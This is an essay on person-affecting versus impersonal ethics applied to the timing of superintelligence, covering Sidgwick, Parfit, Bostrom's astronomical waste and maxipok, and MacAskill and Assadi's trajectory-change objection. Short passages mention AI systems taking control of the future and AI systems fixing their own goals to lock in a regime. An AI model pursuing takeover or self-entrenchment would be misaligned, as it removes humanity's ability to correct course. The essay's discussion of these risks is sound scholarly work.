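# The impersonal standpoint in ethics and policies that affect future generations

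## What it means to judge a policy impersonally

A government can speed up the development of a powerful new technology with research money, light rules and public contracts, or slow it down with licences, moratoria and treaties. Speeding it up delivers the benefits while the people now alive can still enjoy them, but slowing it down may allow time to make the technology safer. Which policy is better depends partly on facts about the technology and partly on whose good the policy should serve, which those facts cannot settle.

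Moral philosophers distinguish two broad standpoints for judging a policy. From a person-affecting standpoint, an outcome is good or bad because of what it does for particular people, usually those who already exist or will exist whatever the government chooses. From an impersonal standpoint, what matters is how good the outcome is overall, and everyone counts equally, whenever they live and whether or not they would have existed under a different choice.

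The person-affecting and impersonal standpoints usually lead to the same advice. Clean water, for example, is good for the people who drink it and also makes the world better. The advice diverges over decisions that change who will live, or how many, and it diverges most when a policy alters the chance of human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers such a decision, which is whether and when to build artificial intelligence far more capable than people. He describes both paths as dangerous. Without superintelligence, people will keep dying of disease and old age, and the world will stay exposed to its present hazards. Building it might remove most of those hazards, or it might kill everyone. He observes that each individual's risk of dying stands out from the person-affecting standpoint, while the central concern from the impersonal standpoint is the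 risk to humanity's whole future.

### Three ideas that travel together

People who recommend judging policies impersonally tend to combine three ideas, but a reader can accept one or two of them and reject the rest.

Impartiality among existing people is the least controversial part of judging a policy impersonally. It means that a benefit of a given size matters equally whoever receives it. When a minister decides where to build a flood barrier, for example, a life saved in a distant province counts as much as one saved in the minister's own constituency.

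Time neutrality extends the same treatment to harms and benefits at different times. Suppose a store of toxic waste will leak and injure a hundred people who will exist however the government stores the waste. Someone who is neutral about time regards the injuries as equally bad whether the leak comes in eight years or in eighty. She may still give the later leak less weight because it is less certain to happen. But she rejects pure time preference, which gives a harm or benefit less weight only because it comes later.

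A much stronger claim is that outcomes have impersonal value, meaning that one outcome can be better than another even though it is better for nobody in particular. Imagine two histories of the world. Everyone alive over the next two centuries does as well in one as in the other. In the first, people then stop having children, the last generation lives comfortably, and the species ends. In the second, humanity continues for many thousands of years and its members live good lives. Nobody in the first history is worse off because it is shorter, since the people who would have come later never exist to be deprived. Anyone who still thinks the second history is better because of the lives in it accepts impersonal value.

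The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached all three ideas in the nineteenth century, at different points in the argument of *The Methods of Ethics*. He starts with a single life. A prudent person, he argues, should give "Hereafter" neither less nor more regard than "Now", apart from differences in certainty and in how much happiness a given period can hold. "Hereafter" here means the later years of one's own life, not later generations. He then extends the reasoning from the moments of a life to the members of a society. Just as a person's good on the whole is made up of goods at different times, universal good is made up of the goods of different individuals, and none of these matters more than another "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The phrase is figurative and refers to a judgement made without favouring anyone.

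Sidgwick turns to future generations later, in the chapter on the meaning of utilitarianism. He holds that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, and that posterity's interests should concern a utilitarian as much as those of contemporaries. He again makes an exception for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether there will be any human beings left to affect. He then raises the "further question" of how people should use their influence over how many others will exist. He answers that more people are better if average happiness stays the same. If average happiness falls as numbers grow, one should weigh the happiness of the added people against the loss to the rest, and the best population size is the one that gives the greatest product of the number of people and their average happiness. He thought many utilitarians had largely overlooked this point.

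*Intergenerational Justice* restates in logical form the classical utilitarian aim that everyone should be as happy as possible: for any person, if that person exists, he should be as happy as possible. This aim covers every person at every date but gives no reason to bring additional happy people into existence. Impartiality and time neutrality together therefore do not answer Sidgwick's "further question".

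About a century after Sidgwick, Thomas Nagel argued in *Equality and Partiality* that every person is divided between a personal standpoint, concerned with their own life and attachments, and an impersonal one, from which that life is one among many. Without the impersonal standpoint, he held, people's perspectives would still conflict and sometimes agree, and people could bargain, but there would be no morality. Nagel also divided reasons for action along these lines. As the philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains the distinction, an agent-relative reason is a reason only for a particular agent to promote something, while an objective reason (which Nagel later called agent-neutral) is a reason for anyone to promote it. My wish to finish my novel gives me a reason to work on it but may give a stranger none, whereas my being in agony seems to give anyone within reach a reason to help.

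Nagel's impersonal standpoint is broader than the notion used in arguments about extinction. A person can step back from her own life, see herself as one among billions who are just as real, and still conclude that only people who exist, or will exist whatever she does, have any claim on her. She would then be taking up the impersonal standpoint in Nagel's sense while rejecting impersonal value.

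Derek Parfit did most to put impersonal value at the centre of the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* lists him among the philosophers who acknowledged the *Methods* as a vital source. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked how to compare outcomes that contain different people. The best-known difficulty he raised, the non-identity problem, is that a policy that changes who is born may lower future quality of life without making anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

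### Bostrom's two definitions

For technology policy, the most useful statement of the contrast is at the start of the strategy chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). From the person-affecting perspective, we ask whether a proposed change would be in "our interest" on balance and in expectation, where "our" covers all morally considerable creatures that already exist or will come into existence whether or not the change occurs. The impersonal perspective gives those creatures no special consideration. It "counts everybody equally, independently of their temporal location", and it attaches great value to bringing new people into existence, provided that their lives are worth living, with more happy lives being better.

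The person-affecting group includes future people who will exist whether or not a policy is adopted, but for a large technology policy there are few such people. By changing how people work, travel and fall ill, the policy also changes which couples meet and when they conceive, and after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. The 2026 paper uses a simpler version, in which the person-affecting perspective focuses on the interests of existing people. This simplification probably makes little difference for a choice as big as the timing of superintelligence.

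Bostrom's impersonal definition combines the claim that everybody counts equally with the claim that more happy lives make an outcome better. Many people who accept the first claim would hesitate to accept the second. Someone might think human extinction would be a calamity beyond the deaths involved, because it would end science, music and a long shared history, yet doubt that each additional happy person makes the world better. Her judgement is also impersonal. Bostrom offers the distinction for a first-cut analysis and concedes that it barely hints at the moral complexities, so it would be unfair to hold him to the wording. But the second claim matters a great deal once the argument involves numbers of lives.

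### Expected value, existential risk and an example

The definitions use three notions that need explaining before anyone can do a sum with them.

The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue that is equally likely to save a hundred people or nobody has an expected value of fifty lives. Bostrom uses the phrase "in expectation" in this sense. Not everyone agrees that expected value is the right guide when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous, but participants in the debate commonly use it.

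A life worth living is one that contains more good than bad for the person who lives it. Sidgwick counted good and bad as pleasure and pain, and thought that human life is positive on average. His evidence was that the great majority of people, in the great majority of conditions, act as if death were one of the worst evils, and that criminal justice rests on the same assumption. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people might dread death whether or not their lives were good. Sidgwick acknowledged that thoughtful people had denied his conclusion. The conclusion matters for policy because, if future lives were on the whole bad for those who lived them, adding more of them would make the outcome worse.

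An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples are an asteroid strike large enough to kill everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, though the tyranny might leave billions alive. For the people living at the time, extinction means a very large number of deaths. Judged impersonally, the loss also includes the absence of everyone who would have lived later.

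A simple calculation shows how large this difference can be. Suppose that a fast policy would give each of the 8 billion people now alive 10 more years of life, say through earlier medical advances, but would add 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction in the near future. Suppose also that each person would otherwise have 40 years left. Bostrom uses this 40-year figure, rounded from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 years and a median age of a little over 30.

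If we first count only people alive today, the fast policy gives 8 billion people 10 more years each, or 80 billion life-years. It also carries a 1 per cent chance that they each lose 40 years, an expected loss of 3.2 billion life-years. (Extinction would also cost them the extra ten years, so the net expected gain is 76 billion life-years rather than 76.8 billion.) The gain is 25 times the loss, so for people alive today the fast policy is well worth the risk.

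An impersonal judgment also counts the people who would live later. If humanity would otherwise continue at 8 billion people for a million years, the future contains 8,000 trillion life-years. One per cent of that is 80 trillion life-years, a thousand times what people alive now stand to gain.

| Whose life-years count | Gain from the fast policy | Expected loss from 1 point of extinction risk | Added risk at which gain and loss balance |
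|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 80 billion | about 3.2 billion | 20 percentage points |
| Everyone over the next million years | 80 billion | about 80 trillion | about 0.001 percentage points |

The last column may be the more informative one. People who care only about the living should accept the fast policy until the added risk reaches one in five, when an 80 per cent chance of 50 years is worth the same as a certain 40. People who count the whole million years should refuse it if the added risk exceeds roughly one in a hundred thousand. The two groups can agree on every fact about the technology and still differ by a factor of 20,000 over how much risk is tolerable.

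This result does not depend on a future as long as a million years, or on confidence that humanity would last. With 1 percentage point of added risk, the expected loss exceeds the gain once the future at stake is longer than about a thousand years at the present population. If humanity had only a one in ten chance of surviving for the million years, and the future were otherwise negligible, the expected loss would still be 8 trillion life-years, a hundred times the gain.

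Impersonal value is the main reason the sum includes the 80 trillion years of life in the second row of the table. Impartiality already applies in the first row, where a year of one living person's life counts as much as a year of another's. Time neutrality rules out discounting years because they come late. Neither principle adds the 80 trillion years, because the people who would live them will exist only if extinction does not happen, and so fall outside "our interest" on Bostrom's person-affecting definition. A politician can sincerely care about leaving clean rivers to her grandchildren's generation without giving any weight to the second row.

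The example is artificial in that it treats all life-years as equally valuable, assumes that future lives are worth living, and assumes that the fast policy has no effect on human survival beyond the 1 point. The last assumption is the least realistic.

### What the standpoint leaves open

Someone can judge outcomes impersonally without being a utilitarian. A utilitarian also believes that the good consists of happiness or welfare, that one should add it up across people, and that the right act is the one that produces the most. Nagel accepted impersonal value but, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, thought that reasons of autonomy limit what morality can require of people in the service of it. He thought that deontological reasons, which are reasons not to maltreat others in certain ways oneself, limit what morality can permit. He was less sure about special obligations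 to those close to us, and allowed that a purely agent-neutral account might accommodate them. In the case of technology, someone could agree that the slower policy leads to the better outcome but deny that a state may withhold a cure from a dying patient to achieve it.

Sidgwick drew a stronger conclusion, finding it evident that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. But we can have some reason to promote the good of all, other things being equal, without having a duty to promote it that outweighs every promise and loyalty. Sidgwick conceded part of this in practice, since he thought that each person should mainly look after a limited number of others, even with a view to universal good. He also saw that the same total of happiness can be distributed in different ways, and added a principle of equality to decide between them. Others also judge impersonally but give equality,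 or the claims of the worst off, more weight in what makes an outcome good.

The impersonal standpoint also does not determine a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people or different people. A hundred people with a wellbeing of 10 each have a total of 1,000, while a hundred and fifty people at 8 have a total of 1,200. The larger group is the better outcome on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, but the smaller group is better if outcomes are ranked by average wellbeing. The table above implicitly uses a sum. Under a simple averaging rule, a further million years of lives exactly as good as the earlier ones would leave the average unchanged, so the 80 trillion would not affect the comparison.

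An impersonal judge need not prefer slower development. She does in the example because it assumes that speed adds to the risk of extinction and slowness adds nothing. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the technology would bring a substantial existential risk of its own but would also reduce others, including those from asteroids, natural pandemics, wars and technology races. If the fast policy added 1 percentage point of extinction risk through accidents with the technology but removed 2 points of risk from other sources, the expected gain would be 80 trillion life-years and the impersonal case for speed would be overwhelming. Bostrom adds that this reasoning assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives, and that delay may be better if the risk declines over time. Whether faster development of a given technology raises or lowers the overall risk of extinction is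 an empirical question.

The person-affecting standpoint does not always favour speed either. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary and commentary written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, agrees that the standpoint probably favours speeding up many technologies at present, since people alive now may die before the benefits reach them. Its commentary adds that people who hold this view should fear existential risk again once society has some modest chance of greatly extending life, because the living would then have far more to lose. In the example, if each of the 8 billion people could already expect more than about a thousand further years, they would lose more expected life-years from 1 point of extinction risk than they would gain from the ten extra years, so they would have reason to refuse the fast policy for their own sake.

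## The impersonal case for safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed, even though anyone who counts future lives has a reason to hurry. If humanity could one day support a vast number of people living well, then each year before that happens is a year of good lives lost. Bostrom's estimate of how many lives a delay would lose was so large that speeding up technology seemed more valuable than almost any other way of doing good.

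### What a second of delay costs

Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and it can't be used once it has dissipated. An advanced civilisation could have used it to support people with worthwhile lives. To estimate the loss, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and works out how many people it could support.

The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology, could perform 10⁴² operations per second with the energy of one star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and he thinks that simulating a person's surroundings would take little more. One star could therefore power about 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. If each lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸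 fewer lives. A century lasts about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is some 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Many readers will doubt that a simulated person would be a person, so Bostrom gives a second estimate with only biological humans. He assumes that an average star could sustain 10 billion of them. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean losing more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives.

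Bostrom intends both figures as lower bounds. He mentions an earlier estimate by Milan Ćirković of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, a hundred million times Bostrom's own higher figure, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost energy productively, which no known technology comes close to doing. He also leaves out everything beyond the supercluster, because the larger the region, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation will have settled it first.

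Taken alone, these numbers are a reason to settle the supercluster as fast as possible. Anything that brought settlement forward by one second, even a tiny rise in economic productivity, would add at least ten trillion lives, and few charities could do as much good.

### Why safety is worth more than speed

The calculation so far assumes that humanity will eventually reach the stars and that only the timing is uncertain. Bostrom reverses its conclusion by adding the possibility that humanity never gets there.

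Suppose that a civilisation spread across the supercluster would produce the same amount of value each year for *T* years, and that it must end at a fixed date because the stars burn out. Starting *d* years late then loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total value. If the delay also lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by *r*, it adds *r* times the value of the whole future. The delay is worth accepting as long as *r* is larger than *d*/*T*.

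If *T* is a billion years and *r* is one percentage point, *r* × *T* is 10 million years. Bostrom says a reduction of this size would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

The simple rule, which limits the delay to *r* × *T*, is slightly too strict. If the chance of success is *p* without the delay and *p* + *r* with it, the exact limit is *r* × *T* divided by (*p* + *r*). This is longer than *r* × *T* unless the delay makes success certain. Raising humanity's chances from 50 to 51 per cent, for example, would justify waiting nearly 20 million years.

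The number of lives lost per second does not appear anywhere in the rule. Someone who thinks that only biological people count will put the cost of a second at 10¹³ lives instead of 10²⁹. But that also shrinks what a catastrophe would destroy, and by the same factor, so the exchange rate between risk and delay stays where it was. An EA Forum entry on astronomical waste makes a related point, that the costs of delay may be quite modest in relative terms. What does affect the exchange rate is how long the future lasts:

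| Length of the future | Longest delay worth accepting for 1 percentage point less risk | Risk reduction needed to justify a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.000001 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.001 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 percentage point |

Speed still has value in this argument. Between two equally safe policies, an impartial utilitarian should choose the faster one and would gain an enormous number of lives by doing so. But if the two aims conflict, she should choose safety, and Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be her priority "number one, two, three and four". (He thinks that a utilitarian concerned only with existing people would have to balance the two aims.)

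### How much the argument assumes

Bostrom assumes that the additional lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that even present lives are typically worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. The argument works whether a good life consists of pleasure or of deep relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that more such lives are better.

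That proviso is the assumption of aggregation, which means that one person's welfare does not count for less just because many other people are also living happy lives. Bostrom allows that this may be only partly true. For example, diversity might be one of the things that make the world good, and each additional billion people might add less of it than the last. He thinks a similar conclusion follows as long as some significant component of value keeps increasing as the population grows.

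If aggregation fails because value levels off as lives accumulate, his case is in one respect stronger. Losing a few years from a very long future would then remove an even smaller fraction of its value than *d*/*T*, while extinction would still remove all of it. But the whole future would also be worth less compared with the needs of people alive today, which weakens his case, since someone might reasonably spend her effort on those needs instead.

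The second main assumption is that value does not count for much less just because it lies far in the future. Bostrom says that "some degree" of time discounting could be accommodated, but he is referring to the claim that delay wastes an enormous amount of value. The trade-off between safety and speed is more sensitive to discounting than that claim is. At a steady discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, an endless future has the same weight as a thousand undiscounted years. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where a percentage point of safety is worth about ten years of delay. That is still a long delay by the standards of technology policy, but it is a million times shorter than Bostrom's figure.

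Bostrom's argument also requires humanity to have a long future. Humanity may not last for billions of years even if galaxies do. If it faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, its expected future would be only about ten thousand years.

He also assumes that expected value is the right guide, and he sets aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people, which would make the sums hard to interpret.

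The most important assumption for policy is that delay lowers the risk. *Astronomical Waste* gives a reason to value safety above speed, but it does not argue that going slower is safer. If the extra years go unused, *r* is zero and the delay is a pure loss, though a small one relative to the whole. If other dangers build up in the meantime, *r* may be negative, in which case safety is also a reason to go faster.

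### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule, which he proposed in 2002 and restated in 2013, has the same priority. Under this rule of thumb, people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Unlike maximising expected value, the rule ignores how good an OK outcome is. A future in which humanity survives and does fairly well counts the same as one in which it does superbly. This makes the rule much easier to use. A person choosing between two research programmes has to ask which one makes catastrophe less likely, without comparing civilisations that may exist a million years from now.

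An OK outcome requires more than survival. A permanent worldwide tyranny would not be OK, nor would a world in which AI systems take control, make a future of almost no value, and keep some humans alive much as we keep giant pandas. A permanent ban on advanced technology could also prevent an OK outcome. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom describes safety as the probability that humanity will eventually settle the stars, so a policy that prevented it from ever trying would not count as safe.

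Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, reported that some people in the effective altruism community, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, accepted Maxipok mainly because of Bostrom's argument. Many of them also believed that the best way to follow it was to plan for specific catastrophes. Bostrom told Beckstead that Maxipok does not imply this. Someone might reduce existential risk directly, for example by building asteroid defences, or indirectly, by improving institutions that deal with many dangers at once.

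### Changing the future without saving it

Beckstead accepted that Bostrom had plausible arguments for putting the reduction of existential risk ahead of faster development and ordinary short-run benefits, such as curing a child's blindness. But he objected that Bostrom had not compared reducing existential risk with other ways of permanently changing the far future. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb mainly affected when people had light bulbs, because someone else would have invented them later. The United States Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been a different document, still affects what the government does, and is hard to replace now that it exists. Beckstead called effects like the Constitution's trajectory changes. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example, but the term now usually means a lasting change in how good the future is,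 given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

Under the *r* × *T* rule, trajectory changes are a more serious rival to safety than speed is. Bringing everything forward by a decade gains ten years, a tiny fraction of *T* if the future is long. Making every future year 1 per cent better gains 1 per cent of the future's total value, however long it lasts. If humanity is otherwise almost certain to survive, that is worth about as much as reducing existential risk by one percentage point.

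Beckstead accepted that preventing extinction would do far more good than improving the future by one part in a million. But he thought the size of a problem is only a weak reason to work on it, since it also matters how much others are already doing and how much further effort would help. He therefore proposed a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's, that what matters most is how our actions change the world's trajectory, and that existential risk is one part of that.

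The fullest statement of the objection is by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in a paper that the research organisation Forethought published on 21 January 2026. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept for the sake of argument that the long-term future matters most. They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing useful, and let K₀ be the expected value of the future if one does nothing useful and no catastrophe happens. Let P₁ and K₁ be the corresponding figures if one takes the action. Setting the value of a catastrophe at zero, the action improves the expected value of the future by

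(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok is based only on the first term, so following it leads to bad choices whenever the second has the opposite sign and is large enough to outweigh the first.

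MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this by imagining a world in which advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. The world's governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable from then on.

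If a future without the world government is worth 1, then refusing to form it has an expected value of 0.99, while forming it guarantees 0.95. Forming it has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Following Maxipok would still mean forming it, because that gives the higher probability of an OK outcome. In a future of a billion years, this mistake would lose as much value as a delay of about 40 million years.

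The example depends on the danger lasting for only one century. If the terrorists would otherwise pose the same 1 per cent risk in every century, humanity's chance of survival without the world government would fall below 95 per cent within six centuries, and the world government would be the better choice. The example also depends on the loss being 5 per cent. If the loss were under 1 per cent, Maxipok would give the right answer. The example therefore shows that someone can make the future worse by looking only at the risk of catastrophe, but it does not show that strong world government is a bad idea.

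### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok would be safe to follow if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and if nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it holds, we can make a large difference only by shifting probability from the bad futures to the good ones, and the trajectory term becomes negligible. They trace the idea to Bostrom's reply to Beckstead, where Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad ones, rather than varying continuously. He added that extinction is "quite dichotomous", and that many sufficiently good civilisations might over time approach the best possible course.

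This last suggestion is the first of three possible defences of Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi examine. Perhaps societies behave like an object passing a planet, which either escapes the planet's gravity or falls in. Any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible would then improve until it achieved, say, 90 per cent. This would happen either because people discovered what is morally right and acted on it, or because cultural evolution pushed them the same way.

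MacAskill and Assadi answer with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the world. His society would depend mainly on what he wants. He might learn what is good and not care, or foresee that moral arguments would change his mind and avoid ever hearing them. Evolutionary pressure would not constrain him, since he has no rivals. Even without a dictator, people might fail to work out what is good, or earlier generations' decisions might constrain them.

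A more sophisticated version of the defence relies on future wealth. Selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, so a person who becomes extremely rich gets less and less out of spending more on himself. Moral aims may have no such limit, because there is always another person to help. If future people are rich enough, even those who care only a little about morality would spend nearly all their wealth on moral aims.

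MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no limit either, such as the wish to live as long as possible. Others have a limit for each person but not for the group. A man who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once he is, but if many people want this, they will never stop competing. More importantly, wealthy people who devote themselves to moral aims may have the wrong aims and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favoured god. This seems right to me, at least in that people who sincerely try to act morally won't necessarily converge on the same aims.

 

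In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill (2025) says that if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have achieved.

The second defence holds that a nearly ideal future is easy to reach because value has an upper limit. In one imagined future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an unspoiled Earth with no war and very little suffering. Most of us would not swap this for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better, however much better it was. This suggests that the imagined future already has a good share of all the value there could be. If so, most futures without a catastrophe might be near the limit and differ little in value. An upper limit would also explain why people should not make huge sacrifices for a minuscule chance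 of an enormous benefit.

But the limit has to fall in a convenient range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it and high enough that the world is not already close to it, since otherwise a long future would add little value. MacAskill and Assadi also object that a limit on total value makes the right choice today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, because their happiness counts towards the limit.

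Their most worrying objection concerns futures that are worse than nothing. A paradise ten times larger may not be ten times better, but a hell ten times larger does seem about ten times worse. If good has a limit and bad has none, futures no longer fall into two neat groups, because they can range from neutral to appalling. Given the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, even a tiny probability of a future devoted to suffering could then outweigh all the good that humanity might do. Someone who accepted this would have a reason to want humanity to end, contrary to what Maxipok recommends.

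The third defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. If only pleasure has value, for instance, the best use is whichever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Suppose this arrangement produces over a thousand times more pleasure than the things people are otherwise likely to make. Every other civilisation would then create almost no value compared with one that chose it.

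MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They warn against reasoning from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Cars are also a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, yet General Motors makes them. The relevant comparison is between the best use and likely uses, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which fits the idea that a few experiences are far better than the rest. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them. And few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days (a little under a thousandth of that time) of the best possible experience, followed by years of neutral existence. Human beings did not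 evolve to be happy, however, so our experience may be a poor guide to what is possible.

Even if the best use of future resources is a thousand times better, those resources may be divided among groups with different aims. If one group puts its share to the best use and the others do not, the value of the future will depend on the size of that share, and that value could be 10 per cent or 60 per cent of the maximum. A small change in the shares would then be a trajectory change. This argument is strongest if there are few groups. With an enormous number of independent groups, good and bad choices would tend to average out, and it would be harder for anyone to affect the total.

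MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be unsure which view of the future is right. Someone who gives some credence to an all-or-nothing future and some to a more continuous one should give intermediate outcomes a fair probability. They note that the all-or-nothing view could still dominate the calculation for someone who thinks it unlikely, if far more is at stake when it is true. But anyone who accepts this reasoning should give even more weight to wilder views, on which the best use is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better, and there is no obvious place to stop.

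### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

Someone who gives up Dichotomy could still defend a focus on catastrophe by arguing that nothing else has permanent effects. Extinction is permanent, but empires fall and moral views change, so the effects of a bad constitution might fade over millions of years.

MacAskill and Assadi first point out that this would support a narrower rule than Maxipok. If even a global dictatorship fades in time, the only thing worth preventing is the end of civilisation descended from humans. Such a rule would give no reason to stop AI systems from replacing humanity, since those systems would carry on a civilisation that humans began.

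They also think the premise is false, because civilisation could enter a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They call this lock-in and describe two mechanisms. One is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and check later versions against the original to see whether its goals had changed.

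The other mechanism is the division of space. Star systems are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The first settlers of a system could then hold it indefinitely and preserve their values and form of government there.

Earlier events can matter through these mechanisms even if they would not have lasted on their own. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to find a way to keep it for another twenty. If artificial general intelligence arrives within those twenty years, he can make his rule permanent.

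They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. This judgement concerns technologies that do not yet exist in the required form, and it could be wrong in either direction. For example, an AI system with fixed goals would keep learning about the world, and might apply its constitution in ways its designers never foresaw. But their argument needs only a reasonable chance that some choices will last. A one in ten chance of a lasting 5 per cent loss is as bad, in expectation, as half a percentage point of existential risk.

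### Delaying decisions as well as dangers

Lock-in gives an impersonal judge a second reason for delay. Bostrom's rule covers how long to wait for a lower risk of catastrophe, and a similar rule applies to waiting for a better decision. If a delay would make a future of *T* years better by a fraction *g*, it is worth waiting up to about *g* × *T* years. MacAskill and Assadi suggest giving priority to any event where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. In a future of a billion years, an improvement of that size would justify waiting about a million years.

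A technology can be worth delaying even if it is unlikely to kill anyone. Suppose engineers could ensure that artificial general intelligence always did whatever its owners asked. Bostrom's original argument would then give little reason to wait. But if the first owners could use it to permanently fix the world's form of government, there might be a strong reason to wait until more people had a say, or had thought harder about what they wanted.

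Putting safety before speed does not always require holding back technology. MacAskill and Assadi propose international agreements on AI or limits on computing power to give humanity more time to deliberate, but they also propose delaying particular decisions. Treaties on space resources or the rights of digital beings could lapse unless governments renewed them, and governments could temporarily ban claims to territory beyond Earth. These measures would postpone irreversible decisions while research, medicine and ordinary economic growth continued.

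The method of delay matters too. A moratorium that expires after ten years leaves later governments free to change course. A permanent world authority with the power to suppress a technology might be more effective, but creating it would itself be a lock-in, and the world-government case shows how such a bargain can go wrong. Waiting may also leave the decision to worse decision-makers if powerful countries are becoming more authoritarian. MacAskill and Assadi accept that it can sometimes be right to bring an irreversible decision forward.

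### Maxipok as a practical rule

Bostrom's reply to Beckstead anticipated much of this dispute. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until one arrives at "do what is best", which is true but useless. He granted that a more careful analysis would include effects that the concept of existential risk leaves out, and that global values and coordination might affect the long-term outcome by degrees. But the concept already covers many trajectory changes, since becoming permanently stuck in a radically inferior state is an existential catastrophe.

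Owen Cotton-Barratt defends Maxipok along similar lines against MacAskill and Assadi in his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He regards it as a heuristic that will sometimes give the wrong answer, so he thinks it makes no sense to call it false. He would ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people might realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi test a more exact claim, roughly that in the most important decisions any action that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have accepted that claim even when he broadly accepted Maxipok. To give up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding something better. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi make some suggestions but don't show that people who followed them would do more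 good.

He also suggests a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok already implies that we should avoid them. On this view, the world government that reduces future value by exactly 5 per cent is an unusual case, and an actual world government that imposed authoritarian control for ever might well reduce it by 95 per cent. He admits exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

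These replies seem to me to succeed against the charge that one counterexample refutes the rule.

They are less helpful to a government deciding how to slow down a dangerous technology, because Maxipok goes wrong when safety measures permanently concentrate power, as the most forceful proposals for controlling technology tend to do. A government could keep Maxipok for ordinary purposes and still check any such proposal for its effect on the trajectory term.

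Another advantage of Maxipok is that people with very different values can agree on it, at least where extinction is concerned. Rival states that will never share a view of religion, democracy or the rights of digital beings may still agree not to destroy the world, whereas a plan to decide which values last would set them against each other. A sample debate question in Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, is whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as reducing the risk of extinction. Temporary treaties and bans on early claims in space are among the more promising candidates for such support, since a state can back them without conceding anything about whose values should prevail. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2013 that people who disagree about what is ultimately good could agree to create a civilisation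 able to settle such questions well where they have an answer, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they do not.

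## The case for speed on behalf of people now alive

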